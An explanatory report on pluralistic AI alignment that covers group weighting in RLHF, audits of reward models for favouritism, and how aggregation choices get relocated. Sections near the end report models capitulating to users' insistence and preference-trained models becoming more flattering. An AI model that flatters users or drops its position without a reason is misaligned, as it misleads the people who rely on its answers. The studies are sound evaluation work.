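Comparisons between responses can't show which group is worse off, a problem the max-min training method also had. In the joke example, adding 9 to all of B's values wouldn't change B's choices or the winner of a weighted sum, but it would change the max-min winner from y to x. To use the max-min rule, a developer has to ask people something else, such as whether they find each response acceptable, and then assume that "acceptable" means roughly the same thing to everyone.

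A floor set at the value of a random choice avoids part of this problem. The developer can check it for each person using only that person's preferences, without comparing one person's welfare with another's. But many models may pass that check, and choosing the one with the highest total welfare still requires a common scale.

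## Testing whether the trained model still favours some groups

Setting group weights doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow them. A reward model may predict one group's judgements badly, or training may exploit its mistakes. A developer can check for favouritism with three tests, and a model can pass one and fail another:

| Test | What the developer measures | What a good result can miss |
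|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How often the model mispredicts each group's ratings | The final decision may ignore a group whose ratings the model predicts well |
| Agreement with opinions | How closely the model's preferred survey answers match each group's | People may dislike the model's replies for other reasons, such as their tone |
| Satisfaction | How members of each group rate the finished model's replies | People may reward flattery or overlook errors |

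### Prediction error by group

Jury learning nearly equalised prediction error across racial groups, but only for raters in its training data. *PEBS* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of 5,402 choices by another 278. A group making up a tenth of those 278 people would supply about 540 choices. Even if every choice were independent, the group's accuracy would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test could miss a modest difference between groups.

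A model's error can be higher for one group because its members disagree more with each other, rather than because the model neglects them. If a group's members split 60–40 on every item, a model that makes one prediction per item will be wrong at least 40% of the time. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that a language model's error on a sarcasm dataset was 38% for Black raters and 23–30% for other ethnic groups. Disagreement among the Black raters could explain part of that gap. The study found no difference between groups on two other datasets. It excluded groups with fewer than 30 ratings, but a group with just 30 would still have a margin of error of about 17 points.

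### Agreement with each group's opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which record the answers of 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle then converted the scores into shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67%, 24% and 9%.

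For each group, Elle calculated how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn the model's shares into the group's. With N possible answers, the alignment score is

alignment = 1 − average of (distance / (N − 1))

If 40%, 40% and 20% of a group chose the three answers in the example, the distance is 0.38 and the alignment is 0.81. An alignment of 1 would be a perfect match.

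The reward models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked fairly high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83). It was much less consistent for ethnicity (0.30), so a developer can't assume that a new reward model will favour the same ethnic groups.

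Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself. A reward model that is indifferent between "yes" and "no" will have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and 0.60 with one that splits 90–10. People with strong political views may have low alignment scores partly because they agree with one another. A developer can check this by counting how often the model's top answer is the group's most common answer.

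A model's answers can also match a group's opinions and still show prejudice against that group. Elle gave the same models questions that test for stereotypes, and they all did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups, such as women. Otherwise the models differed widely. One consistently preferred stereotyped statements, while several showed no clear preference.

### Why describing the group did not fix the problem

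Elle tried three ways of telling reward models whose views to represent: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question about the trait that defines the group, with its answer. The effects were small (0.064 to 0.148 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and most models matched the groups better without these prompts. On the stereotype test, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped statements and one less likely.

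These results don't show why prompting failed, but Occhipinti and colleagues, who tested language models as raters, offer a likely explanation. Adding a profile shifted a model's ratings in a direction that often had little to do with the group. The table shows how far three groups' ratings were from the average of all raters, and how far naming the group shifted the instruction-trained models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

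| Group and task | Group's real difference | Change after naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, invented one for women and got the direction wrong for Asian raters.

Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may respond better to prompts. For now, training on a group's answers works better than prompting. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small language models to each of 13 American groups and tested them on survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed. The original models picked the target group's answer 29% of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this to 30%, and DPO training on the group's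 answers raised it to 41%.

Every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for all five traits, even though groups within each comparison had the same amount of training data. The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions, the widening persisted for politics, gender and marital status but remained uncertain for education and income.

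This training brought the models closer to every group's views, but a developer who looked only at the gap would count it as a failure. Reporting the worst-served group's score before and after training, along with the gap, avoids that mistake.

### What models learn from different groups' ratings

Survey answers are a poor substitute for judgements of a chatbot's replies. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected such judgements from 1,095 people, including 563 in the US and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy.

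The table shows the significant differences between groups. An odds ratio above 1 means that the first group named was more likely to give a higher rating.

| Groups | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black and white raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
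| Black and white raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

In the first result, men's odds of calling a reply toxic were 18% lower than women's, which Ali and colleagues inaccurately describe as men rating replies 18% less toxic. If 40% of women called a reply toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. The regressions estimated 70 such effects, so chance alone would make three or four significant. Four of the seven effects in the table had p-values of 0.001 or less, so most of the seven are probably real.

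The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies. Averaged over the seven models:

- Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings.
- Training on white raters' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters' ratings.
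- Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's ratings.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so these are differences of three to five points out of 100. They are evidence that the choice of raters has only a modest effect on a model's behaviour.

The consistency across seven models is weaker evidence than it appears, because all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. The study had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Ratings from a different 138 people might have produced a different model. Training more models on randomly divided groups of raters would show how large a difference to expect by chance, as shuffling the groups did in the earlier test of the ecological fallacy.

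### Did keeping disagreement reduce toxicity?

Ali and colleagues claim that preserving raters' disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They compared five ways of handling toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies, with about three raters per reply. The label counts below follow from those totals and the share of replies on which raters agreed.

| Ratings used for training | Labels | Reduction in toxicity |
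|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous replies only | About 260 | 0.039 |

The 53% figure is how much larger 0.242 is than 0.158. But averaging, which also merges the ratings into one label, achieved about 95% of the reduction that came from keeping them all, and Ali and colleagues found that the two performed comparably. Keeping the ratings separate therefore seems to have added little.

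Majority voting may have done badly because three people using a five-point scale often have no majority. If they rate a reply 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2.67, which the researchers rounded to 3, but the vote is a three-way tie. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one person's rating. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater. It might do much better with 20 raters per reply, or with an odd number of raters answering a yes-or-no question.

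The amount of data also differed. Keeping all the ratings gave about three times as many labels as majority voting, and the unanimous set was about a twentieth the size of the full set. The unanimous set's poor result is therefore weak evidence that labels raters agree on make bad training data. A fairer comparison between keeping all the ratings and majority voting would repeat each majority label once for every rater who judged that reply, so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

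Ali and colleagues also report that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, but they made the yes-or-no set by dropping neutral ratings, which again left less data. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

None of these comparisons tests whether the model served minorities better. A model can become less toxic on average while still producing the remarks that one group finds most offensive. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that inclusive methods improve safety.

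### Bias in the evaluator

The scores also depend on what GPT-4o-mini counts as toxic or emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with the judgments of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. That shows the scores are not arbitrary, but a check with two experts can't establish whether women and men, or Black and white people, would agree with the scores.

This matters most for the finding that training on white raters' judgements produced more emotionally aware models. Most of the language models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested leaned toward white raters by default. If GPT-4o-mini has the same tendency, it would give higher marks to a model that had learned white raters' idea of emotional awareness, even if Black raters preferred the other model. Occhipinti and colleagues tested open models on other tasks, so this is only a possible flaw in the result.

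People from both groups could settle the question by rating both models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If each group preferred the model trained on its own members' ratings, the models would have learned different standards. If both groups preferred the same model, there would be stronger evidence that it is more emotionally aware.

Any AI judge applies some standard, so changing the judge would not remove the problem. A developer can still use an AI judge to screen thousands of replies after checking its scores against ratings from each group.

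### Asking people to judge the finished models

Two years after the PRISM participants gave their ratings, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited them back for *PRISM-X* to try models trained on those ratings. 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, and another received a description of the participant. The other two were trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one of these also learned a separate set of numbers for each person.

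People preferred both trained models to the ordinary model and the one with a description, but learning individual preferences gave only a small advantage over training on the pooled ratings. This is much better evidence than most tests of personalisation provide, because those use simulated users. However, the 530 people who returned may differ from the other 970 original participants, and an average over all participants doesn't show whether any group preferred the ordinary model.

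Satisfaction ratings have their own bias, because a group could give a model high marks for flattering its members. Training on preferences made the models more flattering, more long-winded and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward such behaviour in short conversations, though it may harm them later.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real people did. But they predicted individuals' judgements far less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did, and raised different topics. They are poor substitutes for group members in an audit, because the purpose of an audit is to find differences that don't show up in the overall ranking.

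HUMAINE, the large comparison by Prolific, reports satisfaction by group, but it compares ready-made models, not ways of training on raters' disagreement. In that study, Petrova and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over declared more ties than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% compared with 9.7%). A model's lead may therefore look smaller among older people partly because they choose a winner less often, so an audit should report ties separately.

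### An audit procedure

1. Before training, set aside some raters and all of their ratings. Recruit others from outside the rater pool, preferably through a different vendor, and use prompts that the model hasn't seen.
2. List the groups to compare before looking at any results, including combinations of traits. Suppose 60% of Black women and white men are satisfied, and 80% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, every comparison by race or gender alone shows 70%. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that, on three datasets, language models' labels were least like those of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, but on a fourth the closest groups varied from model to model. A developer should therefore check such a pattern on more than one set of prompts.
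3. Measure prediction error, agreement with opinions and satisfaction for the same people where possible. If the model predicts a group's ratings well but its members dislike the replies, the weights or the later training are more likely causes than the predictions.
4. Have people compare the new model with the old one, in random order and without labels. Also ask whether each reply is acceptable, since someone may prefer the better of two bad replies. Include fixed prompts on contested subjects as well as topics that people choose. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios for safety, because their comparisons on trust and safety so often ended in ties.
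5. Recruit enough people in each group. Detecting a difference between 70% and 60% satisfaction takes about 350 people per group, if each gives one verdict and the developer wants an 80% chance of finding the difference.
6. Report every group's score and number of people, the worst score, and the gap between best and worst. Also report how many people in each group find the replies unacceptable, because a group's average can hide members whom the model serves badly, as the simulations with Community Alignment raters suggested.
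7. Calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, keeping each person's ratings together. A hierarchical model like HUMAINE's steadies the estimates for small groups by pulling them toward the overall average. This can also hide a small group's real objection, so show the unadjusted scores as well.
8. Test the worst-scoring group again with new raters. If 20 groups of 100 people were all 70% satisfied, the lowest score would still be about 61% on average, just by chance. A low score that appears again in a fresh sample is much stronger evidence that the model serves that group badly.

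## Whether the choice of weights has been removed or moved

When an audit shows that a model serves one group badly, better data can help if the model predicts that group's ratings poorly. But if the group has too little weight, someone has to decide how much more it should count, and data alone can't settle that. Critics of jury learning, distributional reward models and multi-reward methods can therefore object that these methods only move the decision about whose view counts.

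### The relocation argument

The objection has four steps:

1. Many systems have to produce one result for everyone affected. A comment stays up or comes down.
2. When people want different results, the system needs a rule for getting from their views to a result.
3. When two reasonable rules give different results, each favours the people who prefer its result.
4. A more accurate model of people's views improves what goes into the rule, but it doesn't choose the rule.

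The argument is sound, but some rules are still better than others. In the joke example, always telling the gentle joke is at least as good for both groups as following a randomly drawn person. Better prediction is also still useful. Jury learning's more accurate predictions for Black raters are an improvement however a developer allots the seats.

The choice can sit in at least seven places:

| Place | What someone decides | How it can change the result |
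|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Who may rate | A strict screening test can cut a group from half the candidates to 15% of the pool |
| Group categories | Who counts as one group | With equal group weights, splitting a group in three gives its views more influence |
| Jury seats | How many seats each group gets | Moving one of 12 seats can reverse a verdict |
| Quantile | How low a score to look at | Objections from 5% of people can determine a joke's score or have no effect on it |
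| Welfare rule | How to trade one group's gains against another's losses | Different rules pick different jokes |
| Safety limits | Which responses to forbid | People who want a forbidden response can't get it |
| Evaluator | Who or what judges the model | A model can meet the judge's standard but not a group's |

Group categories also determine which failures a developer can see. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A.

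### Safety limits as weights

Safety limits apply to everyone, so they may not look like weights. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI systems need a set of non-negotiable commitments and should allow for different values only within those commitments. They acknowledge that this rules out a vast range of preferences that people actually have.

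The joke example shows how such a limit acts as a weight. Under population weights, the chatbot tells the mocking joke. If the developer forbids mocking jokes about religion, it tells the gentle one, as it would if the minority's weight rose from 20% to at least 29%. If the minority were 1% of people, the ban would have the same effect as counting each of its members about 40 times as much as anyone else.

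That may be what a developer wants, because protection from threats shouldn't depend on how many people a threat targets. But the developer has decided whose preferences to override, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting what the limits forbid, who set them and whether they suppress some groups' views more than others'.

### Making the choice explicit

Gordon and colleagues, who developed jury learning, accept that the choice of weights remains and argue that developers should make it openly. They cite a toxicity task on which performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, when the evaluation properly accounted for labels from people outside the majority. They conclude that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so "we have to make a choice". They claim only that jury learning offers a better procedure, and they warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will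 get a racist model.

As a remedy, they propose publishing each jury's composition and letting anyone try other juries. People affected could then object to the selection, much as parties in a US court can object when the other side removes jurors for an improper reason.

Their own study shows why the right to object matters. An explicit choice of jury is easier to criticise than an accidental one, but it isn't necessarily fairer. All 18 moderators they recruited were under 35, 12 were white and four were non-binary. Six expected their juries to call more comments toxic, so at least some had an idea of the likely verdicts when they described their choices. Older moderators, or those from other platforms, might have composed quite different juries.

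Wojtowicz and colleagues, who calculated how different rules affect each person's welfare, acknowledge that whoever sets the weights gains power. But they argue that ordinary RLHF already sets weights through who enters the rater pool, and they say their method makes the consequences "explicit and contestable".

They are right about RLHF, but if a company keeps the calculation internal, only the company can see it. Outsiders can contest it only if the company publishes the weights and their effects, and objections can lead to changes. The calculation can also omit things that matter, because it describes answers by a fixed list of features. If no feature records whether an answer respects a religion, the calculation won't count believers' objections to disrespect as losses.

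### Weights that come from the rater pool

Random dictatorship and pairwise calibration take their weights from the rater pool, although nobody sets them explicitly. If random dictatorship gave every rater in the table's screened pool the same chance, it would pick someone from the disfavoured group 15% of the time. A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions would reproduce that imbalance.

Neither method would reveal the problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship discourages lying whatever chance each person has of being drawn, so a developer can't use this property to determine which chances are fair.

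The weights can also vary by topic. If a group supplies 10% of all ratings but 40% of those on religion, anonymous RLHF acts like a lottery in which that group decides 40% of the answers on religion. A developer may intend this, for example by recruiting specialised raters, or it may result from who happened to be working that day. Adjusting the lottery to match the population would correct an accidental imbalance, but the developer would still have to choose the population, which could be current users, adults in one country, or everyone the answers might affect.

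### Letting each user choose

A developer can avoid choosing one answer for everyone by letting users pick among several models or settings. This works well when the choice affects only the user. For example, someone who likes blunt feedback on a poem can have it without imposing it on anyone else.

The developer still decides which settings exist, what the safety limits are and what the defaults are. One person's settings may also have consequences for others. A personal toxicity filter can hide an insult from its target, but everyone with a more permissive filter still reads it.

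Wu and Bodhwani warn that gains for frequent users can hide losses for others. Suppose 10% of users account for half of all conversations. If a change raises their satisfaction by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by 5, the average per conversation rises by 2.5 points while the average per user falls by 3.5. A developer who reports only the average per conversation gives each frequent user nine times as much weight as each other user.

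### Keeping disagreement visible

A chatbot that adapts to each user may also hide disagreement from all of them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such a system only looks pluralistic. If it agrees with one user that mandatory voting is authoritarian and with another that it is a duty, its answers cover both views, but neither user sees the other view. They want a chatbot to say when a view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason.

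To test this, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user states a view, asks for support and then insists without offering any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user 73% of the time. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, did so 81% of the time. When Claude changed its position, raters judged the change principled in 18% of cases and a capitulation in 49%.

The test supports the concern, but the figures are rough. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward the user's position wasn't always a fault. The scoring rules also required raters to count ambiguous cases as capitulation, which probably inflated the capitulation figure. Both models tested are well behind current ones.

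Vishwarupe and colleagues recognise that their standard for a "principled" change builds weights into the evaluator. Raters who accept only published evidence would score a conversation differently from raters who also accept lived experience. The researchers suggest reporting scores under several stated standards.

Showing disagreement works well when the user will make the decision, such as how to vote. It can't settle whether a comment stays up, and someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to mention. Commercial pressure also works against it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that deployment tends to reward a single coherent style of answer unless institutions explicitly commit to preserving different views.

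### Votes and citizen panels

Another reply is to let the public decide. Tomašev and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, which uses public deliberation to produce the written principles a model follows. The developer's staff no longer choose the principles, but somebody still chooses the participants, the questions and how to combine the answers.

Freedman's adaptive pluralistic alignment, in which a jury of personal reward models votes on candidate answers, shows how much depends on those decisions. Freedman tested four voting rules: plurality, which counts only first choices; instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes; the Borda count; and Copeland's rule. Each jury had 30 simulated raters, either all from one century (the 16th, 20th or 21st) or ten from each.

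The numbers in the table identify the candidate answers that won most often over 200 random draws of each jury:

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4, depending on the rule | 3 | 3 |

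On the first two questions, the voting rule determined whether the 16th century's or the 20th century's favourite answer won. The 16th-century raters probably did well under plurality because they agreed with one another more, which concentrated their first choices on one answer. The draw also mattered, since on gender equality the mixed jury's most frequent winner won only 55–67% of the time.

Freedman's test shows that voting rules can matter even when every group has the same number of seats. It can't show how often they would matter with real people, because Freedman set the simulated raters' values by hand and used only three questions.

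The outcome also depends on who writes the candidate answers and how long raters stay on the jury. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, wrote the candidates, so only its answers could win. Freedman proposes filling the jury with everyone recruited in the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, including raters recruited earlier puts the jury's values at most (ω − 1)δ / 2 away from the population's current values. With a window of five periods and a drift of 0.1 per period, that limit is 0.2. A longer window makes the jury larger but gives past opinion more influence, so choosing its length is also a choice of weights.

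Freedman warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative outcomes. An operator who can see the result under all four rules could choose the one that produces the winner they prefer. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, but a public vote to choose the rule would need its own voters, options and voting rule.

That regress doesn't make voting pointless. Coyne, who distinguished three roles for raters, notes that people often accept majority decisions they dislike, particularly when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. This defence of voting is much weaker for a minority that loses every time.

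### What the ratings are for

The relocation argument treats every disagreement as a contest between groups, but some ratings have a purpose that largely determines the weights. Coyne gives an example for each role:

| Question | Role of the raters | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | The designers' view decides |
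| Is its advice on a drug dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Knowledge counts, and a majority vote may be reasonable |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | The result should reflect the split in the community |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority to decide | Raters should represent the public, and the rule for combining their views needs a further argument |

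This narrows the problem considerably, because nobody needs to balance demographic groups to determine a safe dose. But the developer usually decides which role applies, and a company could keep control of a dispute about offensive jokes by calling it a matter of style. Coyne also leaves open how to weigh one value against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness, and suggests applying the same three roles to that question, which moves the choice to a higher level.

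The roles also make it easier to spot what Coyne calls responsibility laundering, in which a company credits a decision to experts or the public while keeping most of the control. Coyne classifies jury learning as giving raters authority. That classification seems too generous because, by Coyne's own account, authority requires random or representative selection, and in jury learning the developer chooses the jury's composition. A platform that removed a post and said "the jury decided" would be laundering its responsibility, a risk that Gordon and colleagues also recognise.

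### When an AI model picks the rule

Sometimes no person chooses the aggregation rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked three AI models to recommend one of five options to two users who had rated every option. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the highest total, but D is the choice under the max-min rule because it has the highest minimum rating.

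Du tested 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When the request didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models gave a single recommendation without first asking the users 93–98% of the time. When the users kept the choice for themselves, the models did this once in 3,600 responses. They almost always explained the alternatives and asked which the users wanted. The prompt told them to ask, so this mainly shows that a simple instruction works.

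The table shows how often the recommendation was the option with the highest total. Nearly all the others followed the max-min rule.

| Model | Invented ratings, rule not mentioned | Invented ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
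| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so the differences don't come from a lack of ability. They don't reflect fixed policies either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen.

Choosing a film for two people is very different from setting a chatbot's values. But a developer who asks an AI model to "balance" conflicting ratings without specifying a rule may get a different balance from each model, and sometimes from each run, with no record of the choice.

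### When moving the choice is an improvement

Moving the choice of weights helps when it makes the choice easier to see and reverse. If a developer takes a majority vote and discards the individual labels, restoring the minority's views means paying for new ratings. With jury learning, the developer can change a seat and immediately see which verdicts change. A platform could publish the seats, the reasons for them and the share of verdicts that a few alternative juries would reverse, without naming any juror. It could then name the person responsible for the jury's composition and give users a way to challenge it.

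Moving the choice of weights merely hides it when a company describes its model as "calibrated to human preferences" without saying which humans, or picks a voting rule after seeing the winners. The same is true when a company can quietly overrule its citizen panel, or lets users change settings but blames them for harm that its own defaults caused. A company that openly says its staff chose the weights would be easier to hold responsible than any of these, even though it consulted nobody.
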